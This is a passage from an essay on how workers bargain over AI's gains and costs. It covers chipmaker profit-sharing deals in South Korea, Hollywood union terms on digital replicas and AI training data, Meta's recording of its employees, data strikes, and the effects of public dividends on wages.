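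Even a strong union bargains mainly for its current members. The Pacific agreement gave no wage guarantee to the partly registered "B men" or to casual workers who turned up when the docks were busy, and future workers had no vote on it. Suppose a port has 1,000 dockworkers, 4% leave each year and the employer replaces none of them. After ten years, about 665 remain. Nobody has been laid off, but about 335 jobs have disappeared, and the people who would have taken them get no compensation.

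### Ten per cent of SK Hynix's profit

Workers at South Korea's memory-chip factories have the kind of power that dockworkers had. Samsung and SK Hynix make about two-thirds of the world's main type of computer memory, and an even larger share of the specialised memory that AI systems need (Gioino, 2026, *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung’s memory chip plants*). If a factory stops partway through production, it may have to scrap silicon wafers that cost $20,000 each.

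In September 2025 SK Hynix agreed to share 10% of its annual operating profit with its workers for ten years, with no cap on bonuses. The next payment, in February 2026, averaged about $95,000. Financial News (2026) calculated that a worker with a salary of 100 million won would have received about 148 million won.

The following year's bonuses would be much larger. SK hynix expected an operating profit of 250 trillion won for 2026 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages*). Ten per cent of that is 25 trillion won, or about 700 million won for each of the company's 35,000 employees.

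Samsung's workers wanted a similar deal. Membership of their largest union rose from about 6,300 in September 2025 to more than 76,000 in April 2026, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026). During a one-day walkout that April, memory chip output reportedly fell by 18% in the affected shift, and output of chips made for other companies fell by 58%.

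Samsung's union demanded 15% of operating profit with no cap, while Samsung offered 10% and wanted to keep its existing cap, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung strike averted as labor, management reach tentative deal*. An 18-day strike could have cost the company up to 100 trillion won. On 20 May, the day before the strike was due to start, the labour minister stepped in and the two sides settled. The deal was approved by 73.7% of the union members who voted, according to The Online Citizen's *Samsung chip workers ratify wage deal with bonus worth up to US$400,000* (2026).

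| | SK Hynix | Samsung's chip division |
|---|---|---|
| Share of operating profit | 10% | 10.5%, plus 1.5% in cash |
| Duration | Until 2034 | Ten years |
| Profit needed for a payment | Any operating profit | More than 200 trillion won a year until 2028, then 100 trillion |
| How workers receive it | Half in cash, half in shares | The 10.5% in shares, two-thirds of which they must hold for one or two years |
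| Expected average for 2026 | About 700 million won | About 509 million won |

Samsung's profit targets make its special bonus much riskier. If the division earned 201 trillion won in 2027, the bonus pool would be 10.5% of that, or about 21 trillion won, but at 199 trillion there would be no special bonus.

Samsung will divide 40% of the bonus pool across the whole chip division and the rest among its business units according to their performance. Interactive Brokers puts the pool at around $23 billion and the division's workforce at 78,000, so the shared part alone would come to about $118,000 a person, even in units that lost money. Workers in the memory business could get a total of up to 600 million won. The company plans to pay the bonuses in late March or early April 2027, after a vote at its annual shareholders' meeting, according to *Samsung Electronics to pay chip division special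 bonus in spring 2027* (Jie, 2026).

A year after promising to pay the bonus in cash, SK Hynix proposed in 2026 to pay 60% of it in shares. The company offered to make up the difference in cash if the shares closed their first day worth less than the bonus owed (권 and 박, 2026, *메모리 빅2 성과급 주식으로…삼성전자 DS 100%·하이닉스 60%*). Production workers rejected the offer by 25 votes (권 and 황, 2026, *삼성·SK·마이크론, AI 호황에 커진 '성과급 셈법'*).

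In September, SK hynix's unions accepted a deal to receive half of their bonuses in cash, with 57% in favour. Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash* that the deal also lets the company defer up to 3% of wages in loss-making years. Some employees formed a new union to protest against the move away from cash. The company had a written ten-year agreement with a strong union, but its terms were still open to renegotiation once the sums became very large.

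### Complaints about the bonuses

The loudest complaints inside Samsung came from people who make its phones and appliances. Workers in the chip division got bonuses almost 100 times larger than theirs, according to the South China Morning Post's *US$402,000 bonus splits Samsung device and chip workers as anger, feud mount* (2026). One of the phone and appliance workers' unions argued that profits from their products had paid for earlier investment in chips. By July another union had signed up about 55% of the phone and appliance division's 51,700 workers. Samsung's largest union lost members after the deal and reportedly no longer represented a majority of employees (Fan, 2026, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*).

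The chip workers could reply that their division earned 89.2 trillion won of Samsung's 89.5 trillion won operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. But if past investment gives shareholders a claim on that profit, the workers who helped finance the investment seem to have a claim too.

Subcontractors have even less. In spring 2026, subcontracted workers protested outside an SK Hynix factory, according to The Korea Times' *Labor unrest threatens to drag on Korea's manufacturing growth momentum* (2026). Temporary and daily workers in South Korean electronics manufacturing earned an average of 2.69 million won a month in 2025, compared with 7.46 million for regular staff, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Is It Nice to Get Big Bonuses?*. At 2.69 million won a month, a temporary worker would need nearly 22 years to earn 700 million won.

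Jung (2026) reports in *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?* that the leader of one of South Korea's two main union federations wants the bargaining to cover subcontracted workers too. The labour minister suggested "social solidarity wages", which would pass some of the gains down the supply chain. Critics answered that current law doesn't let a third party set one firm's pay according to another's profits, and that it is hard to say who counts as a subcontractor. The government had also discussed a national dividend. Samsung responded with a fund of 5 trillion won over five years for suppliers, training and disadvantaged people. That is 1 trillion won a year, about 3% of what the special bonus would cost if the chip division earned 300 trillion won.

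Shareholders objected that they had not consented to workers taking profits. Some filed police complaints against the chief executives of both companies (Nam, 2026, *Profit-linked bonuses at Samsung, SK unlikely to spread across Korean biz*), and others sued the head of SK Hynix. The industry minister argued that investors bear the risk, and said the government was discussing a law requiring shareholder approval for such bonuses. An economist at Barclays called the deals almost a "free option", because labour law protects workers in a slump and the bonuses reward them in a boom.

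Workers take some of the risk. In 2024 Samsung paid its chip workers no performance bonuses because the division had lost money during a slump in memory prices. Anyone who has to hold shares for two years can also lose money on them. But deferring 3% of wages is a very small sacrifice compared with a bonus worth several years' pay. Requiring a shareholders' vote seems reasonable for sums this large, provided it happens before the work is done, because a later vote would let investors benefit from the promise and then refuse to keep it.

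In September 2026 the labour ministry weakened the unions' position. Under its new guidelines, companies don't have to negotiate over bonuses set as a share of profit, according to The Korea Times' *Labor ministry's new guidelines exclude profit-linked bonus demands from mandatory bargaining* (2026).

By then the demands had spread. Hyundai's union wanted up to 30% of the carmaker's profit, and workers at the messaging company Kakao went on strike for up to 15%, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). In Taiwan, the union at the American memory maker Micron asked for 15% of the company's worldwide operating profit and turned down a one-off bonus.

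The chip bonuses give workers a share of the gains from AI, but they don't compensate anyone who loses a job to it. The dispute at Hyundai is closer to the dockworkers' bargain. The union there has said that no robot may enter a factory without its agreement, and it wants job guarantees before Hyundai brings in the humanoid robot Atlas.

### What American employers have to negotiate

An American union could make the same demand, but the employer might have no legal duty to discuss it. Under the National Labor Relations Act, employers must bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other conditions of employment. Neither side has to agree, but the employer generally can't change these terms until the two sides reach a deal or a deadlock, and the union can strike over them. On other subjects, the employer can refuse to negotiate, and the union can't lawfully hold up a contract to force it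 to.

US law is unclear about whether companies must bargain with unions over automation. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court ruled that a company had to bargain before it replaced its maintenance workers with a contractor's. Justice Potter Stewart agreed, but added that investing in labour-saving machinery was one of the decisions at the "core of entrepreneurial control", which companies could make alone. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the court held that a company did not have to bargain over closing part of its business for economic reasons. It expressly left automation to be judged case by case.

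A union has a better argument if the employer mainly wants to cut labour costs, because the union could offer savings of its own. Suppose a hospital plans to replace 100 clerks with an AI system that would save $2 million a year. The clerks might offer to use the system themselves and let the hospital leave 40 jobs unfilled as people retire. If the hospital were instead redesigning its whole admissions process, it could more easily argue that no offer from the clerks would have changed its decision.

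Even where the employer can decide alone to automate, it must usually bargain over the effects on workers, such as severance pay, retraining and who leaves first. The Supreme Court said this bargaining must happen "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time". But a union has little leverage once the employer has bought the system and no longer needs the union members' work.

The penalty for refusing is also small, usually back pay with a minimum of two weeks. For 500 workers earning $1,000 a week, that minimum is $1 million. If AI cut the company's $26 million annual wage bill by half, the savings would cover that amount in about a month.

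Unions with enough power over wages and other subjects that employers must negotiate can still win more than the law requires, as the East Coast dockworkers did. Most American workers can't try this, because only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union.

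## What can workers bargain for when their work trains AI?

Hollywood's unions have won actors the right to consent and be paid when a studio uses AI to copy their face or voice, but they have won much less over AI training. If a studio sells old scripts or performances to an AI company as training data, the 2026 contracts require it only to tell the union and to meet if the union asks. Most office workers have no contract that covers AI training, and an American employer can usually train AI on their work without paying them extra.

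### From daily work to training data

A company can train a model on finished office work, such as emails, reports and code. It can also use recordings of people at work, which show the steps they took. Suppose an insurance clerk opens a claim, checks the policy date in another window and clicks "reject". A recording pairs each screen with the clerk's next click. During training, the model predicts the click from the screen, and the training process adjusts the model's settings when the prediction is wrong. After enough examples, the model may be able to handle similar claims by itself.

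Workers who correct a model's drafts are also producing data that can train it. If a clerk rewrites two sentences of a letter the model drafted, the employer has a worse version and a better one, and can train the model to prefer the better one.

AI developers have already used most of the good public text on the internet, according to InternetUA's *Кожен ваш клік може навчати штучний інтелект* (2026), so they now want records of how people write documents, analyse data and make decisions. Many employers have the software to collect these records. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that thousands of employers track their workers' location, output or messages. University researchers found that some common monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other personal data with hundreds of outside companies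 without clearly disclosing it.

Copyright rarely helps employees, because the employer usually owns what they produce at work.

### Meta's recordings of its own staff

In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take occasional screenshots, to train AI agents. According to a memo quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026), employees could improve the models "simply by doing their daily work". A spokesperson said in LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) that agents need real examples of people clicking buttons and using menus. RTÉ reported that the recordings covered sites such as Google, GitHub and Slack, and that US staff could not opt out.

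Meta promised not to use the data in performance reviews, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. But Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, envisioned agents doing most of the work, with staff guiding them and checking the results. That promise wouldn't protect an employee whose job an agent later took over.

A petition against the recordings gathered more than 1,500 signatures. By early June, Meta was letting staff pause the software for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Later that month, the company decided to pause the whole programme because of security concerns (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*). Fadilpašić did not say how long the pause would last. None of these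 concessions included extra pay.

Companies do pay outsiders for similar data. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models and write instructions for its AI. A 40-hour week at that rate would pay $6,000. The cases aren't fully comparable, because Meta was already paying its staff for the work that produced their data. But the bankers could turn down the offer, while a Meta employee who objected in April might have had to quit.

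### What the writers got

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, won its main AI terms after a strike in 2023. Studios can't make a writer use AI, and they must disclose any AI-generated material they give a writer, according to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They can't use an AI draft to lower a writer's fee either. If a full screenplay costs $150,000 and a rewrite costs $50,000, a studio can't save $100,000 by generating the first draft with AI and paying a writer only for a rewrite.

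The 2023 deal did not stop studios from training AI on scripts they owned, Fortune (2023) reported. The guild merely kept its right to argue that such training was unlawful.

The 2026 contract (WGA, 2026) adds a duty for studios to notify the guild in writing when they license scripts for AI training. If the guild asks, the studio must meet to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but it doesn't have to agree to any payment. The duty applies only if an unaffiliated company pays for the licence and uses the scripts to train a commercial system open to the public. The clause doesn't require notice when a studio gives the scripts away or uses them to train its own model or a sister company's.

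Negotiations over payment for training stalled early in the talks, according to TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks*. A $1 billion deal between Disney and OpenAI had just collapsed, and the studios used it as evidence that they had no real income from such licences. That might have been a good reason to settle a percentage, since it would have cost the studios nothing until they earned licence income. The guild's more urgent problem was its health fund, which was running short while jobs were disappearing. It won contributions that should add at least $321 million to the fund, according to its summary (WGA, 2026), and accepted a four-year contract instead of the usual three. Associated Press (2026) reported that 90% of voting members approved the deal in April. If studios start earning money from AI licences in 2027, writers will normally have to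 wait until May 2030 before they can strike for a share.

### Paying for an actor's digital copy

SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, has focused on digital replicas, AI copies of a performer's voice or appearance that can be used to create new performances. A studio owns the replica it makes of an actor, but needs the actor's consent to use it and must usually pay the actor again, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Principal Performer Basics* (2024).

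The 2023 terms in SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* require a studio to describe how it will use an actor's digital replica and estimate how many days she would have needed to perform the scenes in person. Suppose an actor earns $1,500 a day and the studio uses her replica for scenes in the same film that would have taken her four days. The studio owes her $6,000, unless her fee already covered those days. She also gets any residuals (payments for reusing a film or show) that she would have earned by performing in person. The studio may still save on crew and locations, but it has little reason to use the replica just to avoid paying her.

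Consent offers actors limited protection on its own because, as SAG-AFTRA has told members, a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a replica. A star has the bargaining power to refuse, but an unknown actor may lose the part to someone who agrees. The union's minimum rates help because they stop actors from undercutting each other on the price of their replicas.

The 2026 film and television contract runs until June 2030, and 91.4% of voting members approved it, according to Screen Daily (2026). The terms in the table come from the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

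| | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica that the producer did not create | Consent, with the price left open | At least the minimum day rate, plus residuals where a human would earn them |
| Replica used to dub a performance into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
| Fully synthetic performer in a human role | Notice and bargaining | The performer must also add "significant additional value" |

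Studios also can't use replicas during a strike if the actor's consent is required and the actor could refuse to work. They can use an actor's fingerprints or iris scans only for security or purposes related to the film. If a studio sells a replica, it remains responsible for how the buyer uses it unless the union approves the transfer. But for training on past performances, actors got much the same terms as writers, with notice and a meeting but no guaranteed payment.

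The directors' union won similar notice of AI training licences in 2026, along with an employer-funded training programme, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026).

### The "Tilly tax"

A synthetic performer looks human but isn't a copy of any recognisable person, so there is nobody to ask for consent. The best known is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. SAG-AFTRA wanted such performers to cost as much as real actors, according to Fortune (2026). Under this idea, nicknamed the "Tilly tax", a producer would pay into a fund whatever a union member would have earned in the role.

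If a role paid $20,000 and a synthetic performer cost $2,000 to generate, a $20,000 tax would bring the producer's total to $22,000, so using the synthetic performer would save nothing. The fund receiving the tax would need its own rule for sharing the money, because nobody could identify the actor who would have got the part.

The studios refused, and two studio sources told TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* that the studios didn't want to set a price for something they weren't yet doing. The studios agreed instead that they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film, even compared with a digital replica of a real actor. Before using one, the producer has to notify the union and bargain. If the producer breaks these rules, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than a human actor would have earned.

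The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". A producer who wants a performer to survive an impossible stunt will have to explain why a replica couldn't do it, but an arbitrator might accept a much weaker reason. The union expects the process to take about a month, which could discourage a producer who has already booked a studio. The tax would have been more predictable, because with arbitration a synthetic performer could cost the producer far more than an actor or nothing extra.

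Advertisers had already accepted a fixed charge for using synthetic performers. Under the 2025 commercials contract, the charge is 1.5 session fees plus pension and health contributions, according to the Joint Policy Committee (2025), which negotiates for advertisers. If a session fee is $800, that is $1,200 before contributions. The extra AI payments go to the performer or, if there is none, to the union's pension and health fund, according to Davis+Gilbert's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025).

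Under the same contract, a performer can consent in advance only to future adverts from the same advertiser and for the same product line, according to SAG-AFTRA's summary (2025). An actor's consent for a company's toothpaste adverts therefore doesn't cover adverts for its shampoo. If the producer first asks for consent on the day of the shoot and the performer refuses in good faith, the producer can end the job but must pay for the day.

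### Charging by the line in video games

Video-game performers went on strike in July 2024, mainly over AI, and stayed out for almost a year. In July 2025 they approved a new agreement with 95% in favour, according to Frankfurt Kurnit (2025).

A company that uses a replica of a performer's voice now owes a session fee for every 300 lines it generates, at about ten words a line, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement Regarding AI Speech* (2025). If the fee is $1,000, the company owes $10,000 for 3,000 generated lines. The minimum pay for a character whose replies are generated during play is 7.5 times the standard rate, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*.

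A payment based on the 7.5 multiple doesn't grow with use. If 100,000 players each heard 30 new lines, the character would speak three million lines. The performer would earn $10 million at the ordinary rate, but only $7,500 at 7.5 times a $1,000 fee. No company would pay $10 million for one voice, so a per-line charge would probably keep such characters out of games. A share of the game's sales would work better.

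When companies first hire a performer, they usually can't ask for consent to use the performer's voice in future games, except those in a planned series. Within 90 days of a game's release, they must report which characters used replicas and how they calculated the pay, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. Without this report, a performer would have little chance of knowing whether a company had generated 3,000 lines or 6,000.

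### A menu of demands

Workers outside entertainment could ask for similar terms. Suppose an insurer has 200 claims handlers, each paid $60,000 a year. It wants to record each of them for 1,600 hours and use the recordings to train an AI system that will let it cut 80 jobs, saving $4.8 million a year in pay.

| Demand | What the handlers would get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Time to object before recording starts | The insurer can go ahead anyway |
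| Individual consent | A right to refuse | Recordings of 50 willing handlers may be enough |
| Limits on use | No use in discipline, and no sale to other companies | The jobs can still disappear |
| $2 per recorded hour | $3,200 each, once | Payment ends when the recording ends |
| 10% of revenue from selling the system | $2,500 each a year if sales are $5 million | Nothing if the insurer only uses it in-house |
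| No layoffs for two years | Up to $120,000 in pay for each of the 80 | No protection in the third year |

The hourly fee would cost the insurer $640,000 in total, which it would recover within two months of cutting the jobs. For the 80 people at risk, the job guarantee is worth far more than any plausible payment for data. The other 120 would gain more from the fee or the revenue share, so a union would have to choose between the two groups or combine the demands. As on the docks, a guarantee for existing staff would not protect future applicants.

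The timing matters more than the exact terms, because the insurer needs the handlers' cooperation only until it has trained the system. Notice therefore has some value if it comes early enough, even though it includes no payment.

### Laws that give workers a say

German workers have the strongest legal support. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. Courts apply this rule even if the employer doesn't intend to monitor anyone. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides, so the council can delay a screen recorder and bargain over its use but can't block it indefinitely.

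Works councils can't always bargain over AI tools that might be trained on employees' work. In 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that a works council had no say over staff using ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer couldn't see the records. The rule it applied protects workers from being monitored by their employer, so it doesn't cover OpenAI's possible use of those conversations for training.

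The EU's GDPR lets countries and collective agreements set more specific rules for employees' data. In December 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that such agreements must still meet the regulation's general standards, so a works council can't agree to weaker protection for the workers it represents. Regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to their employer's use of their data, so the employer usually needs another legal basis, and workers may be able to object to that use.

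The GDPR also lets people ask a qualifying nonprofit to complain or go to court for them. A union that works on data protection may qualify, and could bring one well-prepared complaint for hundreds of workers. Workers can push back by using their rights together, according to RTÉ's analysis. If 500 employees asked for copies of their recordings in the same week, the company would normally have a month to answer them all. According to Doolpa's *Meta Launches MCI* (2026), Meta excluded EU staff from its recordings because local law would forbid recording them. That may overstate the law, which allows monitoring, but under much stricter conditions than American law does.

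The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who get work through apps and websites, including online tasks such as labelling pictures. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Platforms can't collect data while people aren't working, or process data about their private conversations or emotional state. They must explain their automated systems and let workers take their ratings and other work data with them. The directive doesn't require platforms to pay for training data.

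American employees have fewer rights. New York requires employers to give written notice of electronic monitoring, and California's privacy law covers the employees of larger businesses as well as their customers. In 2025 California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Its sponsor introduced a revised bill in 2026. According to the WGA, another California bill, AB 412, would make AI developers tell copyright owners how they had used the owners' material. That would help a freelance author more than an employee, whose employer owns the copyright.

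Unionised workers may have a better route through the rules on workplace surveillance. In 1997 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer had to bargain over hidden cameras in the workplace. A union could argue that screen recording is the same kind of surveillance and demand talks about it, even if the employer has no clear duty to bargain over automation.

### Would a data strike still work?

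In a data strike, people withhold or delete data that a company needs to train its systems. Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen tested the idea in *Data Strikes* (2019) using public collections of film ratings. They removed some users' ratings, retrained a system that recommends films, and measured how much worse its recommendations became. They compared the strike with an ordinary boycott, in which people leave but the company keeps their old ratings.

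The damage grew as more people joined the strike. It also depended on who took part, because a strike by people with similar tastes made recommendations worse for others like them who had stayed. If most horror fans withdraw their ratings, the system has less data for recommending films to the horror fans who remain.

It is much harder to degrade a large language model by withholding data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated how a model's prediction error falls as it is trained on more text. The part of the error that depends on data is 410.7/*D*^0.28, where *D* is the number of training tokens. For a very large model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that part is about 0.094 out of a total of roughly 1.8.

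| Share of the text withheld | Error due to limited data | Increase in total error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.094 | None |
| 10% | 0.097 | About 0.15% |
| 50% | 0.114 | About 1.1% |

Even if half the world's writers withdrew their work, a model's average error would barely change. Newer models also improve by practising tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and programming, which requires less human data.

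But the average doesn't show the effect on particular skills. The formula assumes that the missing text resembles the rest. If every specialist in a rare disease withheld case notes, the total error would hardly change, but the model could become useless to their patients. Recordings of office work are also scarce, because a company can't download them from the web. A strike by most of the insurer's claims handlers could do real damage if nobody else knew its procedures. The strike would have to happen before training, because deleting a recording doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

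Withholding data while continuing to work is risky under American law, which generally protects workers who stop work completely, but not those who stay on the job and refuse part of it. An employer could therefore discipline staff who kept processing claims but switched off the recorder against orders. SAG-AFTRA solved this problem by putting a data strike into its contracts. During a strike, film actors can withhold their replicas as well as their work. Game performers can do the same, except where a game already uses a replica to generate speech as people play.

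### Data labellers and freelancers

Data labellers produce training data as their main job, by tagging pictures, rating chatbots' answers and writing examples for models to copy. Time reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI. They worked for a contractor, Sama, which OpenAI had agreed to pay $12.50 an hour. The former bankers earned at least 75 times as much as the Kenyan workers, largely because far fewer people could do the bankers' work.

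A labeller usually gives up all rights to the work and has no claim if the model succeeds. A strike at one contractor may achieve little, since the AI company can send the tasks to another country. The contractor also can't raise wages much unless its customer pays more. An AI company could fix both problems by setting a minimum wage for every supplier. Paying an extra $3 an hour for a million hours of labelling would cost it $3 million, a small sum for a leading lab. The Platform Work Directive covers only work done in the EU, so it wouldn't help workers in Nairobi.

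Freelancers can be paid for data that isn't entirely theirs. Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real work from past or current jobs. A consultant might earn a fee for a presentation that a former employer owns and colleagues helped write. Those colleagues would not be paid and might never find out.

A freelancer who keeps the copyright can refuse to allow AI training or charge separately for it, but the client can often hire someone who demands less. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told Bussewitz that employers tend to test the most intrusive data collection on workers with the least power. Laws can give these workers some of what a union contract provides. Since 2025, California law has allowed performers with no lawyer or union to escape a contract that lets a company replace their work with a digital replica,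 unless the contract gives a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. The law sets no minimum price, so a performer who needs the job may still sell the replica for very little.

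## Do public dividends help or weaken bargaining and data rights?

An equal dividend probably does little to raise wages directly, though it can help workers with no savings hold out for a better deal. But it weakens workers if they have to give up something in exchange, such as public services or the right to sue.

### How a payment changes the wage

Suppose a worker produces 100 a day for an employer and would have 40 a day without the job, from benefits and odd jobs. The job creates a gain of 60. If the two sides split it evenly, the worker gets 30 on top of the 40, so the wage is 70.

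Now the government pays everyone 10. The worker has 80 with the job and 50 without it, so losing the job would still cost 30, and the wage stays at 70. If the government pays the 10 only to people out of work, the worker still has 50 without the job, but the job now creates a gain of only 50. The worker gets half of that gain, 25, on top of the 50, so the wage rises to 75.

A payment only to people in work has the opposite effect. The job is then worth 110 to the worker and employer combined, 70 more than they would have without it. The worker gets half of that gain, which brings their total income to 75, but the government pays 10 of this, so the employer pays only 65.

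| Who gets the 10 | Wage | Income in work | Income out of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| Everyone | 70 | 80 | 50 |
| Only people out of work | 75 | 75 | 50 |
| Only people in work | 65 | 75 | 40 |

British union officials worry that a basic income would let employers pay workers less. Strappazzon, Hawdale and colleagues (2025), who support a basic income, interviewed officials from ten labour organisations for *Basic Income for Net Zero*. The general union GMB has promised to campaign for the policy, but one of its policy officers warned that employers might use it to justify smaller pay rises. The example supports that fear for payments that depend on having a job, but not for payments that everyone receives equally. John McDonnell, a Labour member of parliament, recalled that some unions had once feared child benefit for the same reason.

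Even the rise to 75 may be too optimistic. The standard bargaining model predicts that each extra dollar of unemployment benefit raises wages by 24 to 48 cents. Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues tested this in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (2020), using four Austrian reforms between 1976 and 2001 that raised benefits for some workers but not others. Wages rose by less than one cent per dollar, and the margin of error in their preferred estimate ruled out a rise of more than three cents. Low-paid workers gained no more than others, although Austrians who quit can claim benefits after four weeks. At three cents per dollar, a payment of 10 to people out of work would raise the wage by only 0.3.

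One explanation is that workers threaten to take another job, not to live on benefits. Another is that neither side expects to walk away, so each tries to outlast the other. In that case, workers' bargaining power depends on how long they can afford to wait.

### Money to hold out

A striker who has $1,500 in savings and spends $500 a week can last three weeks. With the $1,020 that Sanders's fund might pay at first, the striker can last five. An employer with four weeks of stock could outlast the striker without the dividend but not with it.

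The Economic Security Project calls a guaranteed income a "permanent strike fund" in *Guaranteed Income and Worker Power* (2021), which describes a joint project with an American flight attendants' union. The group cites the pandemic, when the US government sent out about $850 billion in cash and low-paid workers then quit in large numbers for better jobs. But employers were also short of staff, which would have strengthened workers' bargaining position anyway, and the group admits it may be too early to draw conclusions. An official at Britain's Public and Commercial Services Union also saw a basic income as a possible strike fund.

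Washington State pays strikers directly under a new law, and had paid 151 people a total of $565,714 by 5 August 2026 (Cornfield, 2026, *Striking workers will need to seek jobs to qualify for Washington unemployment*). That is about $3,750 each, or $763 for each week of benefits. A family of four would get slightly more from Sanders's fund, but the $44 per person from Casar's starting tax rate would replace only a few hours of benefits.

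Strike benefits cost much less than a dividend because they go only to people on strike, but governments can attach conditions to them. In August, federal officials told Washington state that strikers had to look for other work. Each striker must now complete three job-search activities a week, and benefits still end after six weeks. Oregon's law allows ten weeks, according to Fortune (2025). An unconditional dividend would reach strikers without a job-search requirement, though they may have spent a yearly cheque before a strike begins.

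Savings also help people bargain individually. *The effects of savings on reservation wages and search effort*, a Dutch study, found that wealthier people held out for higher pay and wealthier heads of household put less effort into looking for work. *Precautionary Mismatch* (2024) found that wealthier American workers earned more than otherwise similar ones, partly because they had more leverage and partly because they could wait for a job that suited them. These findings are about money people have kept, but recipients in the OpenResearch trial seem to have saved little.

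Poor workers may also settle for less because a failed negotiation would hurt them more. Suppose the worker in the example cares about percentage changes in income, so that going from 40 to 44 matters as much as going from 80 to 88. The standard formula, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, then gives a wage of 66.4 without a dividend and 66.9 with a dividend of 10 for everyone. The dividend makes the worker bolder but raises the wage by only 0.5.

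Holding out works only if the employer needs the worker. *Exit strategy or exit trap* (2022) examines the claim that a basic income gives people the "power to say no" to bad jobs. AI could take away much of that power. If a machine could do the same work for 60 a day, the employer would not pay a worker more than that. Splitting the gain would give a wage of 50. A dividend of 10 would bring the worker's income to 60, still 10 less than before the machine was available.

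### Would a dividend buy consent to job losses?

Workers' Voice (2026), a small American socialist group, sees Sanders's fund as a way for technology billionaires to "buy off the working masses". That motive is hard to prove, and the billionaires have not welcomed a 50% levy. A dividend could still change how people vote. If a new AI system added $100 to everyone's yearly payment and put one person in every hundred out of a $40,000 job, each hundred people would gain $10,000 in payments and lose $40,000 in wages, yet 99 of them would come out ahead.

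Bores's warrants raise a related problem. They pay only if AI companies succeed at replacing workers, which gives a government that needs money a reason to let the replacement continue. Werd I/O's *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* calls the incentives in OpenAI's offer "perverse". Voters might also side with managers during a strike, because a strike that cut an AI company's profits would cut everyone's dividend.

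Some union leaders object that dividends leave workers out of the decisions. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, told Mueller of Semafor in June 2026 that taking equity in AI companies had not been part of the federation's vision. She wants unions to organise and win protections at work and in state law. Callinan, of the Irish union Fórsa, pointed out in April in *Big Tech is writing a New Deal, so where is our government?* that OpenAI's 13-page plan for a new social contract used the word "union" only once. Callinan considers many of the plan's ideas worth discussing but wants workers to negotiate their share of AI's gains, including shorter hours.

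Public service unions have another reason for caution, which is that cash payments could replace public services and the jobs of people who provide them. Pavanelli (2019), in *Why should governments give cash-handouts before providing free, quality public services*, calls a basic income without good services "a neoliberal paradise". A parent who receives $1,020 but loses a $3,000 childcare subsidy is $1,980 worse off. Some members of the Public and Commercial Services Union run Britain's benefits system and could lose their jobs if a basic income replaced it.

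Other labour leaders and unions are more favourable. Andy Stern, who led the Service Employees International Union for fourteen years, inspired Andrew Yang's plan to pay every American $12,000 a year, according to OnLabor. Britain's Musicians' Union has supported a basic income since 2021. Many of its members earn about £20,000 a year and have no employer to bargain with. *Beyond Automation* (2025) argues that a basic income would protect people as AI erodes their bargaining power, but would not fix the causes of inequality, such as unequal access to AI.

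*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) uses a model to explain why a dividend alone would not slow job losses. Suppose ten equal firms sell to the same customers, and a worker who loses a job to AI spends $20,000 less a year. The firm that replaced the worker loses $2,000 in sales. The other nine lose $18,000 in total, but the firm ignores their loss when it decides to automate. All ten firms therefore automate more than is good for them as a group. An equal dividend raises everyone's spending, but each lost job still reduces spending by $20,000. Wage insurance that halved this drop would reduce the other firms' loss to $9,000, and a tax on automation could make the firm that automates pay for that loss. In the model, a dividend works best alongside such a tax.

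### Sharing ownership before the money arrives

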